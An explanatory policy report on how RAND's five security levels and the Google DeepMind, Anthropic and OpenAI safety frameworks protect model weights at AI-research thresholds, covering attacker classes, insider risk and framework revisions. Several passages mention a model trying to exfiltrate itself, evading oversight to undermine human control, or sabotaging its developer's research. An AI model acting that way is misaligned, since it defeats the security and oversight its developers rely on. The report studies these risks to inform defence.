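# Security requirements for model weights at AI research automation thresholds

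## Model weights, their attackers and the five RAND security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The model consists of its weights and its architecture, a much shorter description of how its parts connect. Anyone with a copy of both and enough computer chips can run and alter the model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to protective measures. All three frameworks cover models that can speed up or automate AI research. A framework's AI research threshold is the level of this ability at which it calls for stronger measures, including protection of the weights from theft.

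The usual terms for how strongly model weights should be protected come from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, which defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in 2024. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop. Google DeepMind explicitly states its security targets in these levels, and the other two companies' requirements can be placed on the same scale.

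### What a thief gets

Few organizations can pay for the chips, data and know-how needed to train a leading model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. This spending produces the weights, and a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are for 2023 models, but training a later model also costs far more than running a copy of it.

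The developer's safeguards do not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model. A thief who runs it on other machines avoids the developer's input and output filters, misuse monitoring and power to close accounts. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but a thief can retrain it to comply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the release or alteration of weights as a possible way to remove every safeguard, whether trained into the model or deployed with it.

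A developer cannot get stolen weights back, because the file copies perfectly and the developer cannot know how many copies exist, even after finding one. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND also sees no further value in securing particular copies once a developer has deliberately published the weights.

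Exfiltration is the theft of weights by copying them out of the developer's systems without permission. An outsider, an employee or the model itself may do it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a distinct kind of insider threat, and they expect most defenses against state attackers to work against it too.

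Model weights are among the easier of an AI company's valuable assets to defend. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model, by contrast, run to terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Their size also helps defenders because transferring a single terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days.

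### Models that speed up or automate AI research

Google DeepMind calls a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research "machine learning R&D", Anthropic calls it "AI R&D", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls it "AI self-improvement". The three companies also distinguish degrees of this ability. For example, Google DeepMind has one level for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

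Anthropic (2026) set one of its thresholds at doubling the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace fit into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. This makes the test stricter, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish on the same chips.

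An ordinary stolen model gives the thief only its current capabilities, while one that does AI research may also help to build its successors. Google DeepMind warns that an actor with unrestricted access to a model that fully automates this research, and with enough computing power, could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, with possibly catastrophic results if nobody has a defense. This argument depends heavily on the actor having enough computing power, and critics challenge that assumption. Thiergart and colleagues, who write for a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, give another reason to expect determined thieves. As a company nears full automation, more of its models' value comes from in-house research and less from serving customers, and states then have strong incentives to acquire such a model or to keep rivals from having one.

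### How RAND gathered its evidence

Sella Nevo and four colleagues at RAND wrote the 2024 report with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, after an interim version in 2023. They read academic work, government guidance and press accounts of real breaches, but their main source was interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government national security staff, six people from the information security industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half of the interviewees therefore worked, or had worked, at frontier AI companies. The interviews gave RAND information that was not available in published sources, but they also gave people from these companies some influence over the security levels used to assess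 them.

The RAND team first sorted attackers into five classes and then compiled 38 ways of gaining access to weights, in nine groups. Most of the groups are familiar security threats: running unauthorized code on the developer's machines, misusing someone's login, defeating or bypassing access controls, compromising a supplier, entering the building, and recruiting or pressuring an employee. Another group covers eavesdropping and reaching networks meant to be isolated. The last is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The team kept a method on the list only if there was evidence that someone had used it, if several experts vouched for unpublished cases, or, for newer methods, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely.

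The experts then rated how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND used these ratings to place each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on the attack it addresses. For example, if an attack scores 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for the fourth, the measure against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger two, so a company that thinks only about criminals can overlook them. RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, and adjusted the lists over several rounds of comment.

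The scores are approximate. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of a number, and RAND describes the published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed more about physical intrusion, suppliers and human spies, and about the two strongest classes of attacker, which matter most for a model that states would want. RAND also suspects that its list understates the danger, because most operations by the strongest states never become public. RAND assumed that the state attacker is foreign and works in secret, and a company would find it harder to defend against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

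### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, each defined by an operation's people, time, money and prior access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged. Each measure in the last column is one example from a long list.

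| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login and a log of who had access |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keeping weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
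| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Letting staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by the leading state hacking and intelligence services | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
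| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storing weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements for SL1 to SL3. The requirements rise steeply. For example, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that a strong attacker will know of flaws that the defender does not. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL4, by RAND's account, staff give up noticeably more convenience and productivity, and no one could achieve SL5 when RAND wrote.

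The classes in the table sort operations, and one country can mount operations of more than one class, so the table does not mean that SL3 stops criminals and SL4 stops states. The top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A company at SL4 has therefore prepared for the routine work of a foreign intelligence service, but not for what that service would do if the company's model were among the few things it most wanted. Thiergart and colleagues have this second case in mind for a developer close to automating AI research.

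RAND's wording also gets weaker at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart most of its attackers' standard operations, and an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations. Even a good chance of stopping one attempt may not be enough, since RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation and several attackers may try, or one may try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

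OC3 includes both a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher with almost no budget but a valid pass. RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either costs about the same. The defenses overlap only in part, and the SL3 list combines both sets of measures. SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Another difficulty with classes based on headcount and budget is that AI changes what attackers can do with the same people and money. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's follow-up essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, predicts that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the top grade in its framework, in one of its models. RAND's scores were estimates of feasibility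 in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. If one person with $10,000 can now do what once took ten professionals, the measures that sufficed for SL2 may no longer be enough, even though the definition of OC2 is unchanged.

### Goals and benchmarks

Each RAND level has a goal and a benchmark, and the frameworks depend on the difference between them. The goal is the class of attacker that the system should stop. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND's experts judge to be roughly the minimum for reaching that goal. For SL3, the goal is to stop OC3 attackers, and the benchmark includes an insider-threat program, continuous penetration testing and sweeps of the premises for hidden devices.

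A company can reach a goal through measures that are not on the list of benchmarks. It can also complete the whole list and miss the goal, for instance if somebody left a second, less protected copy of the weights on another system. RAND recognized this and called the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." It was trying to avoid two problems. If given only goals, a company may follow the instructions and remain insecure, and different companies may interpret the same words quite differently. A fixed list draws attention away from the particular weaknesses of the organization using it. RAND claims only that the benchmarks help show whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect or is doing the same job in a slightly different way.

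The lists of measures are also less settled than the goals, especially at SL4 and SL5, where they matter most. The interviewees largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

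Google DeepMind specifies in a footnote to its framework that its security levels refer to RAND's goals and principles, not to the benchmarks. This is a fair reading, given how RAND describes the benchmarks. But it means that a target of "SL3" identifies whom the company means to stop without specifying what it will do to stop them. Such a target is much harder for outsiders to check than a list of measures, which they could, at least in principle, verify item by item.

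### Later work on the levels

RAND has built on the 2024 report twice in 2026 without revising the definitions. On July 20, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, which they call algorithmic insights. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company may aim for different levels for weights and insights, but the insight level means little without a suitable weight level. Secrets are harder to guard than weights because some can be explained in a short conversation.

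The same report compares what a thief gains from stealing weights and from stealing a method. Stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research, but they provide only one model. A stolen method doesn't provide a working model, but a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use it to build successive generations of models. The contrast is weaker when the stolen model can do AI research, because its weights then contain some of the ability to build the next model.

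On August 4, RAND followed with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models. RAND thinks these facilities can be built now with proven technology, provided they use fixed software, limit connections and restrict physical access, and recommends them for national security and emergency work. Research on new models needs more freedom than these restrictions allow.

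Outside RAND, the SL5 Task Force published its draft standard in March 2026, with the stated aim of giving AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The assets to be protected under the draft include model weights, research software, and the data that go into and come out of the models.

### Versions of the three frameworks

All three companies have revised their frameworks, so any description of their requirements needs a date. Anthropic's list of versions ends at 3.3, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the first since the original. OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to address new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

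| Framework | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: September 19, 2023<br>2.0: October 15, 2024<br>2.1: March 31, 2025<br>2.2: May 14, 2025<br>3.0: February 24, 2026<br>3.1: April 2, 2026<br>3.2: April 29, 2026<br>3.3: May 26, 2026<br>3.4: July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: December 18, 2023<br>2: April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: May 17, 2024<br>2.0: February 4, 2025<br>3.0: September 22, 2025<br>3.1: April 17, 2026 |

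## Google DeepMind: a recommended security level for each capability level

Google DeepMind pairs each of the most dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework with a recommended security level, numbered to match RAND's. The latest version of the framework on Google DeepMind's list is 3.1.

The framework's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes extra measures. To derive each CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Three of the five CCLs in version 3.1 cover misuse by people (in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), and the other two cover AI research.

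Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers models so good at understanding their situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google groups this level with the AI research CCLs but gives it no numbered security level. Instead, Google only has to judge that the model's security is adequate.

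### The two AI research levels

Google recommends SL3 at "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). A model reaches this level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google recommends SL4 at "ML R&D automation level 1", which a model reaches once it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs."

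A model that could speed up research does not reach the acceleration level until someone has used it that way, which affects when its protection has to be in place. The automation level depends only on what the model can do. Google does not specify whether "any team" in that level's definition means at least one team or every team. "Every team" is more likely, since earlier versions referred to automating the whole AI research pipeline. That requirement is much harder to meet, because a model that could replace all but one of Google's AI research teams would not qualify. A model that did a team's work at ten times the team's cost would not reach the automation level either.

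Google may also use its own progress in speeding up its research, alongside formal tests, as evidence of whether a model has reached either of these two levels. It can do this because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself. With weapons or hacking, by contrast, outsiders may work much harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's abilities, so the tests have to be conservative. Google's own progress is probably better evidence than a benchmark score, but most of it is visible only inside the company.

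Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but that there has been no significant end-to-end acceleration. If that is correct, the condition for acceleration level 1 is not met, and the SL3 recommendation does not yet apply.

### Why acceleration calls for less security than automation

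Google gives similar reasons for protecting both kinds of model. A thief with unrestricted access to a model that accelerates research could progress faster toward more powerful models. Google warns that this could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, perhaps for a long time. For a model that automates research, Google considers the danger of a rapid jump in a thief's capabilities serious enough to justify "exceptional security", even if that security substantially slows innovation.

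For acceleration, Google does not accept security levels that would substantially hinder innovation. It expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so the weights by themselves have less impact. A company that doubles its pace of research with a model also has, for example, software for running experiments, a large internal codebase and staff who know which tasks to give the model. Someone who steals only the weights gets none of this and might see a much smaller speed-up.

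The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on the thief. A criminal group would struggle to rebuild a leading company's research workflow. A state with its own AI companies already has engineers, chips and workflows it could use with the stolen model, and states are also the attackers most likely to defeat SL3. A thief with enough access to steal the weights may also be able to steal some of the surrounding software. Google does not estimate how much less the weights are worth on their own.

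Google doesn't repeat the workflow argument for automation level 1, where it would be much weaker. A model that can do all the work of a research team can presumably also build much of the software the team relies on.

In footnotes, Google gives examples of what SL3 and SL4 may include. For SL3, it lists measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. For SL4, it adds isolating the weights, strengthening data center security and reducing the number of entry points for attackers. Google notes that security measures also protect against a model that tries to exfiltrate itself. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale specifically for AI research risks, but uses it as the most useful reference available.

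### Security level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation

Google recommends "security level 2+", a level it added to the RAND scale, for all three misuse CCLs. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, a review of training data for signs of tampering, test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, and a response team on call around the clock.

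The reasoning is clearest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model at the CCL for these weapons helps people with low to medium resources to cause severe harm. Google thinks that these people would gain the most from the model but probably couldn't carry out a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for cybercrime groups and insiders. A leading intelligence service could, but its government has other ways to get such weapons. On this logic, the required level of security depends on the most capable attacker who would gain much from the theft. For a model that automates AI research, attackers with the most computing power would gain the most, and they also tend to be the most capable thieves.

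One weakness of this logic is that the thief may not be the final user. A capable group could steal a model and then sell or publish it, giving it to people who could not have stolen it themselves. Google recognizes that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging, but it does not explain why the eventual users' ability to steal the model should determine its protection.

The logic doesn't explain the other two misuse levels either. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, which seems to call for at least SL4. It recommends only level 2+ because automated cyber-defense and social adaptation might limit the damage after a theft, and higher security would probably slow innovation too much. For manipulation, it argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that social defenses are viable. Google therefore also considers whether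 society could cope with a theft and how much the security would slow its own work. Its highest recommendation is for automation level 1 because it fears that there may be no effective defense against rapidly improving AI in hostile hands.

It is hard to tell how level 2+ differs from SL3. The insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers that level 2+ addresses are roughly RAND's OC3, the class that SL3 should stop. Google's numbered levels refer to RAND's goals and not its benchmarks, so two levels aimed at much the same attackers should be nearly identical. The difference may be one of degree, since RAND expects that an SL3 system would likely thwart OC3 attackers, while Google designed the extra measures at level 2+ only to "address risks" from them. Google's examples for SL3 also place more emphasis on preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone.

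Google raised the level for weapons but kept its old explanation. In version 3.0, it recommended plain SL2 on the grounds that the likely users could not mount an OC3 theft. In version 3.1, it repeats this claim but recommends a level with extra measures against attackers of roughly that class. In a review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomed the higher standard as especially valuable now that more people recognize insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. The security that Google recommends for a model that helps build weapons is now less than one full level away from what it recommends for one that accelerates AI research.

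### How a model can pass without the recommended level

Google presents each security level as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models at that CCL. It says its own security may commonly exceed these levels, and it stresses that the whole industry must adopt SL4. It may adjust a recommendation, for instance if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

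Google sets out its own requirements in its rules for accepting risk. For a model at an AI research CCL, these include one condition on deployment and one on security. The deployment condition is that safeguards such as monitoring have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. It applies to releases outside Google and to high-risk internal uses, including automating AI research, but not to further development. The security condition has no such exemption, so it is the only one of the two that a model must meet for Google to continue developing it.

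Google can satisfy the security condition in any of these ways:

- The weights have the recommended level of security.
- Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Suppose a Google model reaches acceleration level 1 while its weights have only level 2+ security, and a rival protects a similar model at SL2. Google could judge its own security adequate and continue without breaking any rule in its framework. This judgment would be based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a thief can get an equivalent model more easily elsewhere, better security at Google prevents little harm.

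This reasoning is sound only if a thief could actually get the other model. Google refers to *publicly available* models with weaker security when it describes how it may adjust its recommendations, but its rule for accepting risk refers only to "other models". That could include a model that a rival keeps private, which a thief would still have to steal. Google would also need to know how well the rival protects that model, and companies have good reasons not to publish such details. Matching other models is only an example of adequate security, and Google does not list the other grounds it would accept.

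For AI research, comparisons with other developers can justify weaker security, but Google's rules as written don't let them justify weaker deployment safeguards. Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors for deploying a model at a misuse CCL, but not at a research CCL.

The option of open release is harder to reconcile with the rest of the framework. It applies to both research CCLs, yet Google warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic. It is difficult to see how the benefits could outweigh the risks for a model at automation level 1, and Google does not specify how it would weigh them.

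It is also unclear who would make these judgments. An "appropriate governance function" at Google must approve external and high-risk internal deployments. For a model at a CCL, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The GovAI reviewer objects that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* leaves open who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind (2025) was more specific in version 2.0, which named three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model approached a CCL.

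### Changes since version 1.0

Google has had a lower and an upper threshold for AI research since the first version, but it has changed the definitions of both.

| Version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab if widely used there, e.g. by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs | None assigned |
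| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can make, or has made, AI progress substantially faster, e.g. twice the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools | Lower: SL3<br>Upper: SL4 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Can automate the work of any Google team that focuses on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Lower: SL3<br>Upper: SL4 |

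The tripling in version 1.0 applies only to algorithmic progress (better methods), while the doubling in version 2.0 applies to AI progress as a whole, which also comes from more computing power. If each source contributes half of overall progress, the two thresholds are about equally demanding. Tripling the algorithmic half and leaving the other half unchanged gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2, which is a doubling overall.

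In version 3.0, Google removed the number, so outsiders can no longer tell how much acceleration is "substantial". It also removed the word "can", so a model no longer reaches the lower threshold just by being able to accelerate research. These changes give Google more discretion. The upper threshold has become easier to reach in one respect, because a model no longer has to be much cheaper than human researchers, as version 1.0 required.

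The workflow argument also first appeared in version 3.0. Google had already recommended SL3 for acceleration in version 2.0, so the argument did not lower the recommended level, but it does explain why Google has not recommended a higher one.

Version 1.0 was more specific about security measures. It used Google's own scale from level 0 to level 4, with approximate equivalents from RAND's interim paper. At level 3, roughly SL4, developers could reach the model only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. At level 4, roughly SL5, people would generally have no access to the weights, and the most valuable models would run on dedicated hardware. But Google put off specifying which level a model at each CCL would need.

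Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each critical capability level (CCL), which Google had not done before, but it replaced Google's own scale with RAND's principles. It also no longer described what Google would do to reach each level, though examples in the footnotes of versions 3.0 and 3.1 restore a little of this detail. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented version 2.0 as setting out "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is fair in that the recommendations were new. However, version 2.0 dropped the earlier SL5-like measures, and no later version recommends more than SL4.

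Google has also weakened what it says about pausing deployment or development. In version 1.0, if a model approached a CCL before the right protections were ready, Google "would" put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the CCL without appropriate security. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may" involve a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold. They only imply that Google should stop, because under their rules for accepting risk, a model that fails the security condition does not have an acceptable level of risk for further development.

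The exceptions have become broader in one way. Under version 2.0, Google could adjust a recommended level if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with publicly available models that have weaker security, and the condition about severe risks no longer applies.

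Other revisions made the framework stricter. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting risk with "if, for example", so they were only illustrations. Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at the research CCLs when it announced version 3.0, and version 3.1 changed "large-scale" to "high-risk", so that a small but dangerous internal use also counts. Version 3.1 also extended the security measures to cover unauthorized modification of the weights as well as theft. This could matter a lot for a model that does AI research, because someone who secretly altered it might also influence the models it helps to build.

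## Anthropic: from required safeguards to recommendations for the industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic required a specific level of security for any model that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It now recommends a security level for such models to the whole industry, but does not promise to meet it itself.

Anthropic expressed its earlier requirements as AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, its own grades of protection. Each grade combines a Security Standard, which protects the weights and related systems from theft and tampering, with a Deployment Standard, which limits misuse by the model's users. Anthropic designed the ASL-2 Security Standard to stop most opportunistic attackers and the ASL-3 Security Standard to stop mainly non-state attackers. It intended the ASL-4 Security Standard to stop theft by states. The ASL scale is separate from RAND's, although the numbering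 is similar.

| Version | AI research threshold | Security for a model that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Required: at least ASL-3 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4: can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher<br>AI R&D-5: can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Required at AI R&D-4: ASL-3<br>Required at AI R&D-5: at least ASL-4 |
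| 3.0 (February 2026) | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Recommended to the industry: roughly SL4 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) to 3.3 (May 2026) | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the expected rate of progress | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

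### From one threshold to two

Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0 because it feared that AI progress could become too fast and unpredictable for the company to evaluate and address new risks. A model reached the threshold if it could do the whole job of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

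Anthropic set the same minimum, the ASL-3 Security Standard, for models that could automate a junior research job and models that could dramatically accelerate the whole field, although the first is much easier to achieve. Beyond this minimum, the company expected to have to protect such models against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration," and to make a strong case about the risk that a model would pursue goals its developers did not intend, according to the copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents.

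Anthropic used an easier test as an early warning. If a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company could conclude without further work that the model had not reached the AI research threshold. Anthropic aimed to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model could handle these tasks, and promised to specify the required safeguards in more detail by then.

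In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold in two. The first, AI R&D-4, was the automation of an entry-level researcher, and it still required ASL-3 security. The second, AI R&D-5, was dramatic acceleration. It required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic warned that an even higher standard might be necessary.

The required minimum for entry-level automation stayed at ASL-3 after the split, but Anthropic no longer expected to protect these models against states. For dramatic acceleration, the minimum rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4. The company also promised to make a case about unintended goals at AI R&D-4, which it had previously only expected to do.

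Anthropic described the changes in version 2.1 as minor clarifications. That is fair for the written requirements at AI R&D-4, since the change affected an expectation rather than a requirement. But a developer will probably automate entry-level research before it dramatically accelerates the field, so separating the two thresholds also postponed the point at which Anthropic expected to need protection against states.

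Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration in terms of "effective" computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. In version 2.2, it estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that more efficient algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run added a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such growth is 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it could produce that much growth in a single year. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the threshold was less precise than it appears.

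### The ASL-3 Security Standard

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws, as well as state programs that specifically target Anthropic. Except on insiders, the standard's aim is close to that of RAND's SL3.

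The company excluded these stronger attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for a model that helps people with basic scientific training make weapons, since a state already has experts. It is less convincing for a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, because a state with its own AI companies could run many copies and would gain more from them than a criminal group could.

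The standard had four parts:

- Anthropic had to identify the likely attackers, the assets they would want and the routes they might take.
- It had to put suitable controls in place, from access restrictions and checks on the software supply chain to monitoring and traps for intruders. It expected security and related work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.
- It had to plan audits of its security, which it expected to include independent tests by expert hackers.
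- It had to document how models running on a partner's systems would meet the same standard.

These requirements let Anthropic choose most of the controls. In October 2024, it published a list of planned controls, which it said was not binding. Staff would lose permanent, high-privilege access to the weights and would need a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company also planned to place fake model weights on its systems as bait and to sweep its premises for surveillance devices.

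*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) criticizes version 2.0 for narrowing the company's aim. Version 1.0 referred to "containment", which covered a model's escape as well as theft by people. Version 2.0 referred only to security and did not mention self-exfiltration. The critique concedes that containment had not really dealt with escape at ASL-3. Many of the security controls would also hinder a model's escape, but Anthropic no longer had to show that they would.

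### The exclusion of insiders

The ASL-3 Security Standard covered "internal employees", but footnotes limited which ones. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to address most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

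The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the sales department without such access would count as a basic insider. Anthropic therefore excluded the employees who could most easily take the weights.

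Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of model the standard covered. For models that help with weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards on the public version, than from theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees could steal the model. But a single employee could give many people access by publishing the weights. The argument is strongest if jailbreaks are much more likely than leaks, and Anthropic did not publish estimates for either.

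For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was mainly concerned that a model working inside the company would sabotage its research, and it argued that this danger did not usually depend on theft. It is therefore unclear why the company required protection against theft for these models. One possible reason is that the standard also guards against tampering, but staff with access to the weights are well placed to tamper with them too.

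In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer required protection against employees with sensitive access. RAND's OC3 class includes such employees, so the standard now aimed at less than SL3.

People at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security should achieve. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, recalls in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that some colleagues thought it should stop even skilled technical staff with authorized access from stealing the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The company had put a large share of its security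 effort into those limits.

### What happened if security was not ready

In version 2.0, Anthropic presented its whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard before Anthropic had met it, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not possible, Anthropic would delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. It did not expect to need such drastic steps often.

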